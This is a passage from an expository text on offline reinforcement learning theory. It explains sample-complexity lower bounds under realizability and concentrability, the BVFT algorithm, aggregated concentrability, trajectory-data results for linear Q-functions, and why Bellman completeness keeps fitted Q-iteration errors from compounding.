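The lower bound also holds for learners that see every state and know the whole family. This is consistent with the loophole because the family is so large that $\ln|\mathcal M|$ grows in proportion to $S$.

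### The hidden subset

Foster and colleagues describe a discounted problem whose final states repeat forever, and they note that three steps are enough. In the three-step version, an episode begins in a start state, and there are $S_1 = S-5$ middle states and four final states W, X, Y and Z. The start state offers two actions:

- "Exit" leads to W, which pays 3/8.
- "Enter" leads to a uniformly random member of a hidden subset $I$ of the middle states.

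In all other states, both actions have the same effect. A middle state in $I$, which the paper calls planted, leads to X with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise to Y. An unplanted middle state leads to Z with probability $\beta$ and otherwise to Y. X pays 1, Y pays 0 and Z pays $\alpha/\beta$. The family has two halves, "low" and "high":

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Share of middle states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
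| Planted state leads to X with probability $\alpha$ | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Unplanted state leads to Z with probability $\beta$ | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of entering | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Value of exiting | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The learner should exit in a low MDP and enter in a high one, and the wrong choice costs 1/8.

Every middle state has the value $\alpha$, which is $\alpha\times 1$ for a planted state and $\beta\times\alpha/\beta$ for an unplanted one. So whatever the choice of $I$, every low MDP has the same Q-function $f_1$ under every policy, and every high MDP has the same Q-function $f_2$. With 1,000 middle states, there are about $10^{299}$ choices of $I$ for the low MDPs alone, but the function class still has only two members.

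An eighth of the records begin in the start state, half in a uniformly random middle state and three eighths in W, X or Y, with both actions equally likely. Concentrability holds because no policy visits any state-action pair more than 16 times as often as the data do. Each pair in the start state, W, X or Y makes up 1/16 of the data, so the ratio is at most 16. Each pair in a middle state makes up $1/(4S_1)$ of the data, and a policy visits a given planted state with probability at most $4/S_1$, because at least a quarter of the middle states are planted. The ratio is therefore at most 16 there too.

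Z is missing from the data, but this does not violate concentrability, because only unplanted states lead to Z and no policy can reach an unplanted state.

### Why a small sample reveals nothing

The rewards don't help tell low MDPs from high ones, because W, X and Y give the same rewards in both and no record starts in Z. The transitions help little more. In a record from a random middle state, the next state is X with probability $\frac12\times\frac14=\frac18$ in a low MDP and $\frac14\times\frac12=\frac18$ in a high one. In both, it is Z with probability 3/8 and Y with probability 1/2.

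The learner can estimate the product of the planted share and $\alpha$, which is 1/8, but it needs $\alpha$ alone. To separate the two factors, it must see the same middle state more than once. The most useful pair is a record of entering that lands in a middle state and another record that starts in that state. The second record must come from a planted state, so it shows X with probability $\alpha$. About 25 such pairs would distinguish $\alpha = 1/4$ from $\alpha = 1/2$ with 90% confidence.

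These coincidences are rare when there are many states. Among $n$ records, about $n/16$ show the result of entering and $n/2$ start in a middle state, so the expected number of useful pairs is $n^2/(32S_1)$. With a million middle states and 1,000 records, this is 0.03. The chance that no middle state comes up twice is about 85%, even if we also count pairs of records that start in the same middle state.

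The proof of Foster and colleagues averages over all possible subsets. It shows that for

$$n \le \frac{(S-5)^{1/3}}{20}$$

the total variation distance between a random low dataset and a random high one is at most 1/2. (This distance is the largest possible difference in the probability of any event.) A learner must then lose at least 1/32 on average in some MDP of the family.

The proof bounds the distance by comparing both halves with a reference MDP in which all middle states behave alike and lead to X, Z and Y with probabilities 1/8, 3/8 and 1/2. The difference from the reference depends on how much two random subsets of the same size overlap, and would be zero if every two subsets shared exactly the expected number of states. An overlap that exceeds the expectation by a fraction of about $1/n$ or more can contribute a term exponential in $n$, but the probability of such an overlap is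 exponentially small in $S/n^2$. These contributions are negligible when $S$ is large compared with $n^3$, which is why the bound has a cube root.

The explicit bound is weak for moderate $S$. With a million states, it rules out only datasets of up to 5 records. The cube root comes from splitting the overlaps into two groups at a single threshold. Integrating the same tail bound over all overlaps shows that the distance stays below 1/2 for every $n$ up to $\sqrt{S_1}$. Counting useful pairs shows that about $30\sqrt{S_1}$ records are enough. This construction therefore requires on the order of $\sqrt S$ records.

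### Polynomial in the number of states

Neither the cube root nor the square root is exponential in the horizon, which is 3 here. The coin-flip instance needs trillions of records with only 100 states, but with 100 states here, a learner could estimate the whole table from a modest dataset.

Even so, a bound that grows with $S$ defeats the purpose of a function class, which is to make the number of states irrelevant. For the patient record with 100 yes-or-no entries, the theorem shows that datasets of up to about 540 million records can be too small, and the square-root version raises this to about $10^{15}$. Every three additional entries double the theorem's figure. Since $S$ can be as large as we like while $C$, the horizon and the function class stay the same, no bound in terms of those three alone can hold.

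A learner that can play episodes needs about 25 of them, whatever the number of states, because it can enter each time and check whether the reward is 1 in a quarter or half of the episodes. The gap of 1/8 between the two first actions does not help the offline learner. Merely estimating the value of entering is just as hard, because it means telling 1/4 from 1/2. If the learner has to come within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the largest possible value, the bound rises to the order of $S^{1/3}/\varepsilon$ in a variant where only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the episodes and records involve the hard problem.

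If the two functions also serve as features, with $\phi = (f_1, f_2)$, every policy's Q-function is linear with $d=2$, and the coin-flip bound $(d/2)^H$ is only 1. LSTD uses only averages over the data, and those averages are the same for low and high MDPs, so LSTD would fail on this instance even with unlimited records. A learner that looks up each middle state's transitions separately would eventually succeed.

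### When extra data do harm

If the records came only from planted states, the learner could estimate $\alpha$ from a couple of dozen of them. The difficulty comes entirely from records of states that no policy can reach. Foster and colleagues call this *over-coverage*. Concentrability does not prevent it, because $C$ measures only whether the data contain enough of what policies visit. The learner cannot discard the irrelevant records, because it does not know which middle states are unplanted, and each candidate function gives planted and unplanted middle states the same value.

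Xie and Jiang (2020) had already shown, in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, that over-coverage can mislead their algorithm, Batch Value-Function Tournament (BVFT). In their example, $\gamma=0.9$ and an episode starts in $s_0$, where action $a_1$ is worth 1 and action $a_2$ is worth 1.9. No policy can reach the state $s_3$, which gives a reward of 1 and leads to $s_4$, a state worth 0. The data include $s_3$ but not $s_4$.

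| | $s_0$, $a_1$ | $s_0$, $a_2$ | $s_3$ | $s_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Q^*$ | 1 | 1.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong candidate | 7 | 1.9 | 7 | 10 |

BVFT pools the records of $a_1$ with those of $s_3$ because each candidate gives the two the same value. Under the wrong candidate, a record from $s_3$ has value $1 + 0.9\times 10 = 10$ and a record of $a_1$ has value 1. There are twice as many records from $s_3$, so the average is $(10+10+1)/3 = 7$, which equals the wrong candidate's value. BVFT therefore detects no error in this candidate and may choose $a_1$, which loses 0.9. The problem disappears if we delete the records from $s_3$.

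Because transitions are deterministic in this example, Bellman error minimisation would reject the wrong candidate, which gives $a_1$ the value 7 when the records of $a_1$ imply 1. The failure is specific to BVFT and related methods that pool the same records. With random transitions, the hidden subset makes every algorithm fail.

### Data that a policy could have collected

Nobody could have recorded the data for the hidden subset by running episodes, because half of the records start in random middle states and no policy reaches the unplanted ones. The second theorem of Foster and colleagues covers data that a policy did collect. The records come from the first two time steps of a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random, in equal parts. There are again two actions and two candidate functions, and the class contains every policy's Q-function. For any $C\ge 64$, a learner whose data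 satisfy concentrability with constant $C$ may still need at least a constant times

$$\min\Big\{\frac{S^{1/3}}{(\log S)^2},\; 2^{C/32},\; 2^{1/(1-\gamma)}\Big\}$$

records to come within a fixed distance of the optimum.

If policies can reach the unplanted states, they can also reach Z, and a single reward from Z reveals the answer. The construction makes Z very hard to reach by replacing the middle states with $L$ layers. Entering leads to layer $l$ with a probability proportional to $2^{-l}$. The planted states of each layer lead to X or Y. The unplanted states lead to Y or to planted states of the next layer, except in the last layer, where they lead to Y or Z. Entering also leads straight to Z with a probability of order $2^{-L}$.

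Only a fraction $2^{-L}/8$ of the records start in Z, so a learner with far fewer than $2^L$ records has probably never seen the reward from Z. Without that reward, the last layer is another hidden-subset problem that the learner cannot solve. The value of the layer before it then also stays uncertain, and so on back to the first layer.

The extra layers weaken the coverage. As few as one in $2L$ states of a layer are planted. After the first move, policies reach only planted states, while the data are spread over the whole layer. The concentrability constant can therefore grow with $L$, but it is at most $32L$, which gives the exponent $C/32$. Foster and colleagues call this milder mismatch weak over-coverage, since every state is now reachable but the data over-represent states that matter less.

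With $C=640$, an effective horizon of 20 and $10^{30}$ states, all three terms are between one million and about two million. But at $C=64$ the second term is only 4, and the theorem gives no useful bound. The result for arbitrary data is much stronger in this respect because it holds at $C=16$. For data from a real policy, the theorem does not rule out a method whose sample size grows exponentially with $C$ but does not depend on $S$. Foster and colleagues also leave open whether complete episodes would help more than single transitions.

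### Comparing two candidates at a time

BVFT was the first method to learn from realizability alone, for arbitrary function classes, under a condition on the data. The condition, *push-forward concentrability*, requires constants $C_{\mathcal A}$ and $C_{\mathcal S}$ such that

$$\mu(a\mid s)\ge \frac1{C_{\mathcal A}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{P(s'\mid s,a)}{\mu(s')}\le C_{\mathcal S} \quad\text{for all } s,a,s',$$

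with the same bound $C_{\mathcal S}$ for the distribution of starting states. The overall constant is $C = C_{\mathcal A}C_{\mathcal S}$. Unlike ordinary concentrability, it also constrains transitions out of states that no policy reaches. The hidden-subset data violate it, because unplanted states lead to Z and no record starts there. If 5% of the records started in Z, the ratio for Z would be at most 15, and the first reward from Z would show whether to enter.

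The algorithm works as follows:

1. Round the values of every candidate function to a grid.
2. For each pair of candidates $f$ and $f'$, group together all state-action pairs on which both have the same rounded values.
3. Apply one Bellman update to $f$ using the data, averaging the result within each group. Record how far the result is from $f$.
4. Give each $f$ the largest distance it obtains against any $f'$, choose the candidate with the smallest such score, and act greedily with respect to it.

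The averaged update in step 3 is the exact Bellman update of a different MDP, in which all members of a group share the same average reward and transition probabilities. Like any discounted Bellman update, it leaves exactly one function unchanged. If $Q^*$ is constant on every group, that function is $Q^*$. $Q^*$ therefore gets a score near zero against every opponent, while a wrong candidate gets a large score when its opponent is $Q^*$. Comparing two wrong candidates can only raise the scores of wrong candidates, so it doesn't hurt the selection of $Q^*$.

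Grouping by all candidates at once would also work in principle, but there would be far too many groups. With 100 grid values, two candidates produce at most 10,000 groups, but 20 could produce $10^{40}$.

With a finite class and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, Xie and Jiang prove that BVFT finds a policy within $\varepsilon V_{\max}$ of the best from

$$\tilde O\Big(\frac{C^2\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^4(1-\gamma)^8}\Big)$$

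records, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. If the class contains only an approximation of $Q^*$ with error $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$, the policy loses up to an additional $(4+8\sqrt C)\,\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}/(1-\gamma)^2$.

The bound does not depend on the number of states, but it is very large. For a million candidates, $C=20$, $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, it is about $7\times10^{15}$, ignoring constant factors, compared with about $3\times10^8$ for fitted Q-iteration under Bellman completeness. Half of the exponent of $1/\varepsilon$ comes from the number of groups, and the other half is the usual statistical rate.

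The algorithm is also slow, because it compares every pair of candidates, which means $10^{12}$ pairs for a million functions. Xie and Jiang therefore suggest using BVFT to choose among a few value functions produced by other algorithms. For 20 functions, BVFT makes 400 comparisons, and the only requirement on the functions is that one of them approximates $Q^*$ well.

On the hidden subset, BVFT compares only $f_1$ and $f_2$. It puts all middle states in one group because both functions are constant there. An average middle state leads to X with probability 1/8 and to Z with probability 3/8. The update gives $\frac18\times1+\frac38\times\frac13=\frac14$ for $f_1$ and $\frac18\times1+\frac38\times1=\frac12$ for $f_2$, the values these functions already have there. Without a reward from Z, both candidates get a perfect score.

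The tournament also narrowed the search for a proof of the conjecture. Any method that reliably picks $Q^*$ from two candidates extends to arbitrary classes through pairwise comparison, so Xie and Jiang concluded that if the conjecture was true, a counterexample with just two functions had to exist. Foster and colleagues found one a year later.

### What push-forward concentrability demands

Ordinary concentrability is already a strong requirement, because it applies to every policy, including bad ones. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) illustrates this with a one-step choice between a good and a bad action. If only one record in 1,000 contains the bad action, $C$ is at least 1,000, even though the good action is easy to find.

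Whether the data are enough also depends on the dynamics. Chen and Jiang consider another large tree with a single best final state. They prove that finding this state takes a number of samples exponential in the horizon, even if the learner chooses the data distribution and its function classes satisfy both realizability and completeness.

Push-forward concentrability restricts the dynamics further. Adding up the inequality $P(s'|s,a)\le C_{\mathcal S}\,\mu(s')$ over all next states gives

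$$C_{\mathcal S}\;\ge\;\sum_{s'}\max_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a).$$

With deterministic transitions, the right-hand side is the number of states that have a predecessor, so BVFT's guarantee is no better than what a tabular learner could achieve. In an extreme example by Xie and Jiang, there is only one action and the state never changes, so $C$ is at least the number of states. Ordinary concentrability holds with $C=1$ if the data follow the distribution of starting states. BVFT still works in this example, so the condition is stronger than necessary for the algorithm to work.

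The condition is reasonable when transitions are highly random and pass through a few hidden factors. Suppose that the starting-state distribution and every next-state distribution are mixtures of the same $d$ fixed distributions. If the data consist of states drawn from an even mixture of these $d$ distributions and actions chosen uniformly at random, $C$ is at most $d$ times the number of actions. With 20 distributions and 5 actions, $C$ is at most 100 regardless of the number of states, and the learner does not need to know the distributions.

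Chen and Jiang give a similar example for ordinary concentrability. An agent moves through a small grid but sees only images of its surroundings. With 100 cells and 4 actions, some mixture of policies collects data with $C=400$, even though the number of possible images is unlimited. For push-forward concentrability, data from policies may not be enough, because the condition also covers hidden factors no policy can reach.

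The proof needs the stronger condition because errors spread according to the averaged MDP of step 3, which allows transitions that the real MDP does not. In the example with $s_3$, it leads from $s_0$ to $s_4$. Averaging preserves push-forward concentrability, because if several transition probabilities are at most $C_{\mathcal S}\,\mu(s')$, so is their average. It does not preserve ordinary concentrability, even if a real policy collected the data. Xie and Jiang construct an MDP in which $C$ is a small constant and the data reach some state at depth $t$ with a probability of order $p^t$, for some small $p$. The averaged MDP reaches that state with a probability of order $(2p)^t$, so the ratio between the two probabilities doubles with each step and is about 1,000 after ten steps.

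## Does it help to have complete episodes recorded from one policy?

The lower bounds of Foster and colleagues rely on unusual data, from states that no policy can reach or from only the first two steps of an episode. Real datasets more often consist of complete episodes, such as a patient's whole treatment history, and these would make the hidden-subset problem easy. If the policy that recorded them enters the subset half the time, about 50 episodes are enough, because every episode that enters it also shows the final reward. After 2021 it was therefore still possible that realizability and concentrability are enough when one policy has recorded complete episodes.

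In March 2024, Jia and colleagues proved that complete episodes are not enough for sample-efficient learning, at least for policy evaluation. Two months later, *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári, 2024) gave a positive result for finding a good policy, which requires the Q-function of every policy to be linear in known features.

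### Merging states that look alike

In a large state space, almost every state appears at most once in a dataset. If every function in the class gives two states the same values, the learner cannot tell them apart, even if they lead to different states. The natural approach is to pool their data, as BVFT does.

Pooling replaces the real transitions with averages. Suppose that the target policy $\pi$ is deterministic and that the states at each step fall into groups whose members the class cannot separate. The aggregated probability of moving from group $G$ to group $G'$ is

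$$\bar P(G'\mid G) = \frac{\sum_{x\in G}\mu_h(x,\pi(x))\,P(G'\mid x,\pi(x))}{\sum_{x\in G}\mu_h(x,\pi(x))}.$$

With unlimited data, this is the fraction of records that move to $G'$ among those that start in $G$ and take $\pi$'s action. Starting from the true initial distribution and applying these probabilities step by step gives $\bar d_h(G)$, the frequency with which $\pi$ would visit each group if the averages were the real dynamics. The *aggregated concentrability coefficient* compares these frequencies with the data:

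$$\bar C_\varepsilon = \max_h\ \max_{\mathcal I:\ \bar d_h(\mathcal I)\ge\varepsilon}\ \frac{\bar d_h(\mathcal I)}{\mu_h(\mathcal I,\pi)}.$$

Here $\mathcal I$ is a collection of groups at step $h$, and $\mu_h(\mathcal I,\pi)$ is the share of step-$h$ records that start in $\mathcal I$ and take $\pi$'s action. The threshold $\varepsilon$ excludes groups that have little effect on the value.

In the hidden-subset example, ordinary concentrability is at most 16, but the aggregated coefficient is infinite. The two candidate functions merge all middle states, so in the aggregated model a policy that enters can reach Z, where no record starts.

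Jia and colleagues prove that this coefficient, rather than the ordinary one, determines the worst-case cost of evaluating a policy. For the upper bound, they adapt BVFT to policy evaluation. For values between −1 and 1, the number of records it needs is at most of order

$$\frac{\bar C\,H^6\,\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^4},$$

where $\bar C$ is the largest aggregated coefficient over all pairs of candidates, with each pair defining its own groups and with the threshold $\varepsilon^2/H^2$. Push-forward concentrability is always at least as large as $\bar C$, so this bound implies an evaluation counterpart of Xie and Jiang's guarantee.

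The lower bound starts from any transition model, any grouping and any data distribution, and constructs a family of evaluation problems with a class of only two functions. Ordinary concentrability stays the same up to a constant factor, yet every algorithm needs at least about $\bar C_\varepsilon/\varepsilon$ records on some member of the family. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of $H^6/\varepsilon^3$ and logarithms. The lower bound is a worst-case result, so an individual problem with a large coefficient may still be easy.

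### An example with three states per step

It remains to find a problem in which the data come from a real policy at every step, ordinary concentrability is moderate and the aggregated coefficient is huge. The example of Jia and colleagues has three states at each step, which we can call early, late and out, and two actions:

| State | Go | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| early | late | early with probability 1/2, otherwise out |
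| late | out | late with probability 1/2, otherwise out |
| out | out | out |

An episode starts in the early state with probability $(H-1)/(2H)$, in the late state with probability $1/(2H)$, and in the out state with probability $1/2$. The target policy always takes the go action. The policy that collects the data takes it with probability $1/H^2$ and otherwise takes the wait action. The early and late states form one group, and the out state forms another.

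The target policy leaves the group within two moves, so from step 3 onwards it is always in *out*, which holds at least half of the data. With $H=20$, the ratio of the policy's visit frequency to the data's is largest at step 2, where it is about 14,000. In general, this largest ratio grows like $2H^3$. Jia and colleagues show that the coefficient is at most $8H^3$ even when it is taken over all policies.

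The aggregated model behaves differently. Waiting shrinks the early and late shares of the data by the same factor, so the data in the group stay mostly early. In the aggregated model, a policy that goes therefore moves from the group to the group with high probability at every step. The model has no record of whether the policy has already used up its one move from early to late. For $H=20$:

| Step | Target policy in the group, real | Target policy in the group, aggregated | Share of the data in the group |
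|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.0010 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.086 | 0.0000010 |

The aggregated frequency falls slowly, while the share of the data halves at every step. At step 20, only one record in 400 from the group has the action "go", so the aggregated coefficient is about 34 million. With 40 steps, ordinary concentrability is about 119,000 and the aggregated coefficient is about $10^{14}$. In general, ordinary concentrability is $O(H^3)$ and the aggregated coefficient is $2^{\Omega(H)}$, as long as $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/15.

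### Why an unreachable reward can matter

The lower bound's construction makes the group at step 20 affect how many samples it takes to evaluate a policy that is never in that group.

Two worlds differ in the reward for going from the group at the last steps, which is positive on average in the first and equally negative in the second. All members of a group must have the same value, or the function class could separate them. To equalize the values, Jia and colleagues add to every step a bonus state that gives a reward of 1 and a penalty state that gives −1, with no further reward in the episode after either. Every ordinary state leads to one of these two with a total probability of $2/H$, normally split evenly, and making the split uneven changes the state's value.

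Let $v_h$ be the common value of the group at step $h$ in the first world. A late state leads to out, which is worth nothing, so late states must have a tilt of $v_h/2$ towards the bonus. An early state leads to a late state worth $v_{h+1}$, which is more than $v_h$, so early states must have a tilt towards the penalty. (This ignores a factor of $1-2/H$ in the transitions.) Since $v_h$ is $v_{h+1}$ times the aggregated probability of staying in the group, the two tilts average to exactly zero over the data. In the second world, all tilts are reversed, so they also cancel.

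The target policy's value is therefore positive in one world and negative in the other, because of the bonuses and penalties it collects along the chain. But a learner that cannot tell early states from late ones sees bonuses and penalties equally often in both worlds. The only other evidence is the reward at the end of the chain, which the data almost never contain.

The construction replaces each state with many copies and hides which copies are early and which are late, as in the hidden subset, so that the learner cannot tell the states apart. The proof requires the number of copies to exceed roughly the cube of the number of records. The hard problems therefore take a number of records exponential in the horizon but, unlike the coin-flip instance, they also have exponentially many states.

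Jia and colleagues state the lower bound for estimates accurate to within $\varepsilon$. However, the values in their two worlds differ by only about $\varepsilon/H$, so an estimate of 0 is accurate to within $\varepsilon$ in both. The argument does work for an accuracy of order $\varepsilon/H$. The conclusion still holds, because 20 times the accuracy should require a few hundred times as many records, not millions of times as many.

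### From single transitions to complete episodes

These instances settle the question for admissible data, meaning single transitions from one policy, but complete episodes would make the same instances easy. If an episode goes twice in a row and is still in the group after the first move, it must then be in a late state, because going from a late state leads out of the group. The next transition therefore reflects the tilt of late states alone, and bonuses outnumber penalties in only one of the worlds. With $H=20$, the data policy goes twice in a row with probability 1 in 160,000, so the learner would need many episodes, but polynomially many are enough.

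Jia and colleagues remove this leak with a construction that works for any hard evaluation problem with admissible data. They replace each step before the last with $K$ copies of itself.

1. In the first $K-1$ copies, the target policy's action leaves the state unchanged. The other action replaces it with a fresh draw from the data distribution of that step.
2. In the last copy, the original transition and reward occur.
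3. The new data policy flips a fair coin between the two actions in the first $K-1$ copies and follows the old data policy in the last one.

The target policy never uses the replacement action, so its value is unchanged. The data policy almost always uses it at least once per block, and the state that then enters the original transition is independent of everything earlier in the episode. A complete episode of the new problem therefore contains little more than a set of unrelated single transitions from the original problem. Anyone with admissible data could assemble such episodes, so a method that succeeds with complete episodes would also solve the original problem.

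With $H=20$ and $K=61$, a block has no replacement with probability $2^{-60}$. The chance that this happens at least once in a billion episodes is about 1 in 60 million. Concentrability at most doubles. The class still has only two functions, because the value of the replacement action is the average value of a fresh draw, a single number per step, and each candidate function can include its own list of these numbers.

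Evaluating a policy can therefore take $2^{\Omega(H)}$ complete episodes, with two actions, two candidate functions and concentrability of order $H^3$, where $H$ is the horizon before the copying. The new episodes are longer, with 1,160 steps in the numerical case. To hide the information in exponentially many episodes, $K$ must grow in proportion to $H$, so the new horizon is of order $H^2$. The bound is then exponential in the square root of the new horizon, which still grows faster than any polynomial.

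The theorem concerns policy evaluation, and the class is only required to contain the Q-function of the target policy. The exit gadget of Wang and colleagues does not turn it into a result about finding a policy, because a learner could depart from the target policy after entering, and the class need not contain the best policy's Q-function. Jia and colleagues left that case open, and Liu, Snyder and Wei proved a negative result for it in 2026.

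### What changes when every policy's values are linear

Assuming that the target policy's Q-function is linear does not avoid the lower bound. If the two candidate functions of Jia and colleagues are used as features, that Q-function is linear with $d=2$. The positive result of Tkachuk and colleagues requires the Q-functions of all policies to be linear in the same features, together with concentrability.

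The reason comes from Weisz, György and Szepesvári's analysis of online learning, which shows that the probability of reaching a next state is linear in the features if the choice of action in that state matters. Their proof subtracts the Q-functions of two policies, so it requires a linear class that contains both. The result implies that two state-action pairs with the same features are equally likely to lead to any state where the choice matters, so early and late states could not share features if a later choice in the group mattered. A learner that merges states by their features can therefore only miss differences in the probability of reaching low-range states, where the choice of action has little effect.

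With complete episodes, the learner doesn't have to estimate the values of those states. In the small MDP that illustrated the online result, left and right have the same feature, but right gives a reward of 1 immediately and left gives it only in the next state, U. A learner with single transitions has to add an estimate of the next state's value to the recorded reward. If it estimates U's value as 0.8, the regression targets are 0.8 for left and 1 for right, and no linear function fits both. With complete episodes, it can add the reward recorded in U instead, and both targets are 1.

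In general, the learner assigns every state a probability of being skipped, which is 1 for a very low range and 0 for a high one. The target for a recorded step is the sum of the rewards up to the first state that is not skipped, plus the estimated value of that state. Suppose that the next three states have skipping probabilities of 1, 0.7 and 0, the recorded rewards are 0.2, 0 and 0.5, and the second and third states have estimated values of 1 and 0.6. The episode stops at the second state with probability 0.3 and at the third with probability 0.7, so the target is

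$$0.3\,(0.2+0+1) + 0.7\,(0.2+0+0.5+0.6) = 1.27.$$

If the skipping probabilities are right, the expected value of these targets is linear in the features for any estimate of the later values, as regression requires. Computing a target takes several consecutive states from the same episode. Single transitions cannot provide them, because the state that ends one record almost never starts another.

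The target also uses the reward of each step. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies episodes with only one overall score. But it assumes completeness, and it finds that the missing step rewards introduce an extra factor of $H$ in the error.

### Guessing which states to skip

The learner does not know the ranges, or the list of about $4d\log\log d + 16$ parameter vectors per step that would bound them. The method of Tkachuk and colleagues considers every possible list. For each one, it runs the regressions backwards and keeps all parameters that are statistically plausible. It rejects the list if plausible parameters make clearly different predictions on the data. Among the remaining lists, it chooses the one that gives the highest estimated value at the start state and acts greedily on that list's estimates.

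The correct list is not eliminated, so the predicted value is at most slightly below the optimum. The predicted value is also close to what the chosen policy achieves, because concentrability ensures that predictions which agree on the data also agree, up to a factor of $C$, on the states the policy visits. Skipping a state loses little value because the recorded action there is almost as good as any other.

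*Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, the October 2025 follow-up, evaluates a target policy by looking for a list under which skipping hardly changes that policy's value. It does not choose the list with the highest predicted value, because the target policy may be a bad one. In the recorded states, it compares an estimate for the target policy's action with an estimate for a mixture that follows the data policy wherever it skips. Computing the mixture requires the data policy's action probabilities, which the method for finding a policy does not need.

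The follow-up also tightens the 2024 analysis. Up to logarithmic factors, the numbers of episodes that are enough for an error of $\varepsilon$ are:

| Task | Episodes | With $d=10$, $H=20$, $C=10$, $\varepsilon=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a policy (2024) | $C^4H^7d^4/\varepsilon^2$ | $1.3\times10^{17}$ |
| Finding a policy (2025) | $C^3H^7d^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $1.3\times10^{15}$ |
| Evaluating a policy (2025) | $C^5H^7d^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $1.3\times10^{17}$ |

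An error of 1 is 5% of the largest possible total reward here. These bounds are polynomial and do not depend on the number of states, but they are far too large for any real dataset. Nobody knows whether they are close to the best possible.

The theorems have other limits. Searching over all lists is computationally infeasible, although Zheng's 2026 algorithm for finding a policy is efficient. The 2024 analysis still holds when the features are only approximately linear, but with the numbers in the table the error can be at most about $3\times10^{-11}$, again ignoring logarithms. The episodes must also come from a single policy whose actions depend only on the current state. Some MDPs have no single policy that covers everything, and the proof does not directly extend to a dataset that mixes episodes from several policies.

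The follow-up credits Foster and colleagues with showing that learning from complete episodes is impossible for nonlinear classes that contain every policy's Q-function. But their lower bounds do not cover complete episodes, so they leave that case undecided.

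## How does Bellman completeness stop the errors from multiplying?

When the data consist of single transitions, realizability is not enough, even if the data cover everything a policy can reach. Most analyses of offline learning therefore also assume Bellman completeness, which restricts the function class. Its effect is easiest to see in fitted Q-iteration (FQI), used here to find a good policy.

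FQI starts from any function $f_0$ in the class $\mathcal F$. In round $k$, it computes the target $r + \gamma\max_{a'} f_{k-1}(s',a')$ for every record and picks the $f_k$ in $\mathcal F$ that fits these targets with the smallest squared error. After the last round, it outputs the greedy policy, which takes the action with the largest $f_k$ in each state. In the version that Chen and Jiang analyse, every round uses the same $n$ records.

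The best prediction of a target from $s$ and $a$ is its average given $s$ and $a$, which is the Bellman update $(\mathcal Tf_{k-1})(s,a)$. Completeness guarantees that this function is in $\mathcal F$, so every round is an ordinary regression with the best predictor in the class, as in the one-step problem. Realizability alone guarantees this only when $f_{k-1}$ is $Q^*$.

### One small error per round

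The norm $\|\cdot\|_\nu$ is the root-mean-square size of a function when state-action pairs follow the distribution $\nu$. The proof by Chen and Jiang combines three facts.

1. **Every regression is accurate on the data.** With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error $\eta = \|f_k - \mathcal Tf_{k-1}\|_\mu$ satisfies $\eta^2 \le 56\,V_{\max}^2\ln(|\mathcal F|^2/\delta)/(3n)$ in all rounds at once. The square on $|\mathcal F|$ covers every possible target function, because $f_{k-1}$ depends on the same records.
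2. **Concentrability carries the error over to other policies.** If some policy produces $\nu$, then $\|f_k - \mathcal Tf_{k-1}\|_\nu \le \sqrt C\,\eta$.
3. **The Bellman update does not enlarge an old error.** Since $Q^* = \mathcal TQ^*$, the triangle inequality gives
$$\|f_k - Q^*\|_\nu \le \sqrt C\,\eta + \gamma\,\|f_{k-1} - Q^*\|_{\nu'},$$
where $\nu'$ describes the next state and a suitable action there.

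Some policy also produces $\nu'$, so the same inequality applies to the last term. Unrolling it bounds the total error by $\sqrt C\,\eta/(1-\gamma)$ plus $\gamma^kV_{\max}$, which comes from the arbitrary starting function. The factor $\sqrt C$ multiplies only the new error of each round, while the inherited error shrinks by $\gamma$. With $C=20$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the first term is at most $45\eta$. If $\sqrt C$ also multiplied the inherited error, that error would grow by a factor of about four each round and about a million over ten rounds.

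Acting greedily multiplies the error bound by another factor of $2/(1-\gamma)$. For a million candidate functions and $\delta=0.05$, the bound with explicit constants requires about 46 billion records for a loss of $0.1\,V_{\max}$. After 73 rounds, the remaining error from the starting function adds less than $0.01\,V_{\max}$.

Munos and Szepesvári had analysed a closely related method in 2008, including for infinite function classes. According to Chen and Jiang, the error in that analysis falls as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many records. Their own bound falls as $n^{-1/2}$ under exact completeness, so halving the error takes four times as many. The rate improves because the noise in comparing a candidate with the best function shrinks as the two get closer.

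### Feature coverage instead of concentrability

Wang and colleagues use a weaker form of completeness for evaluating a single policy $\pi$. *Policy completeness* requires the update $\mathbb E[r + f(s',\pi(s'))]$ to be linear for every linear $f$ with values of size at most $H$. It is weaker because it constrains only the updates for $\pi$, which involve no maximum over actions. Under policy completeness and feature coverage, LSPE succeeds with a number of records polynomial in $d$, $H$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\lambda_0$.

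In the exact error formula for LSPE, $e_h = n_h + M_h e_{h+1}$, the second term comes from regressing the next step's error on the current features. Under policy completeness, the expected next error is linear in those features, so the regression reproduces it, apart from sampling noise, at every state-action pair, including pairs missing from the data. This inherited error cannot grow because it is an average of next-step errors, which is never larger than the largest of them.

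Each regression still adds an error. If that error has root-mean-square size $\eta$ on the data and the features are spread perfectly, it is at most $\sqrt d\,\eta$ anywhere. Over 20 steps with 8 features, the total is at most $57\eta$. By contrast, LSPE multiplies the last-step error by about a million on the coin-flip instance.

### Why the coin-flip instance is not complete

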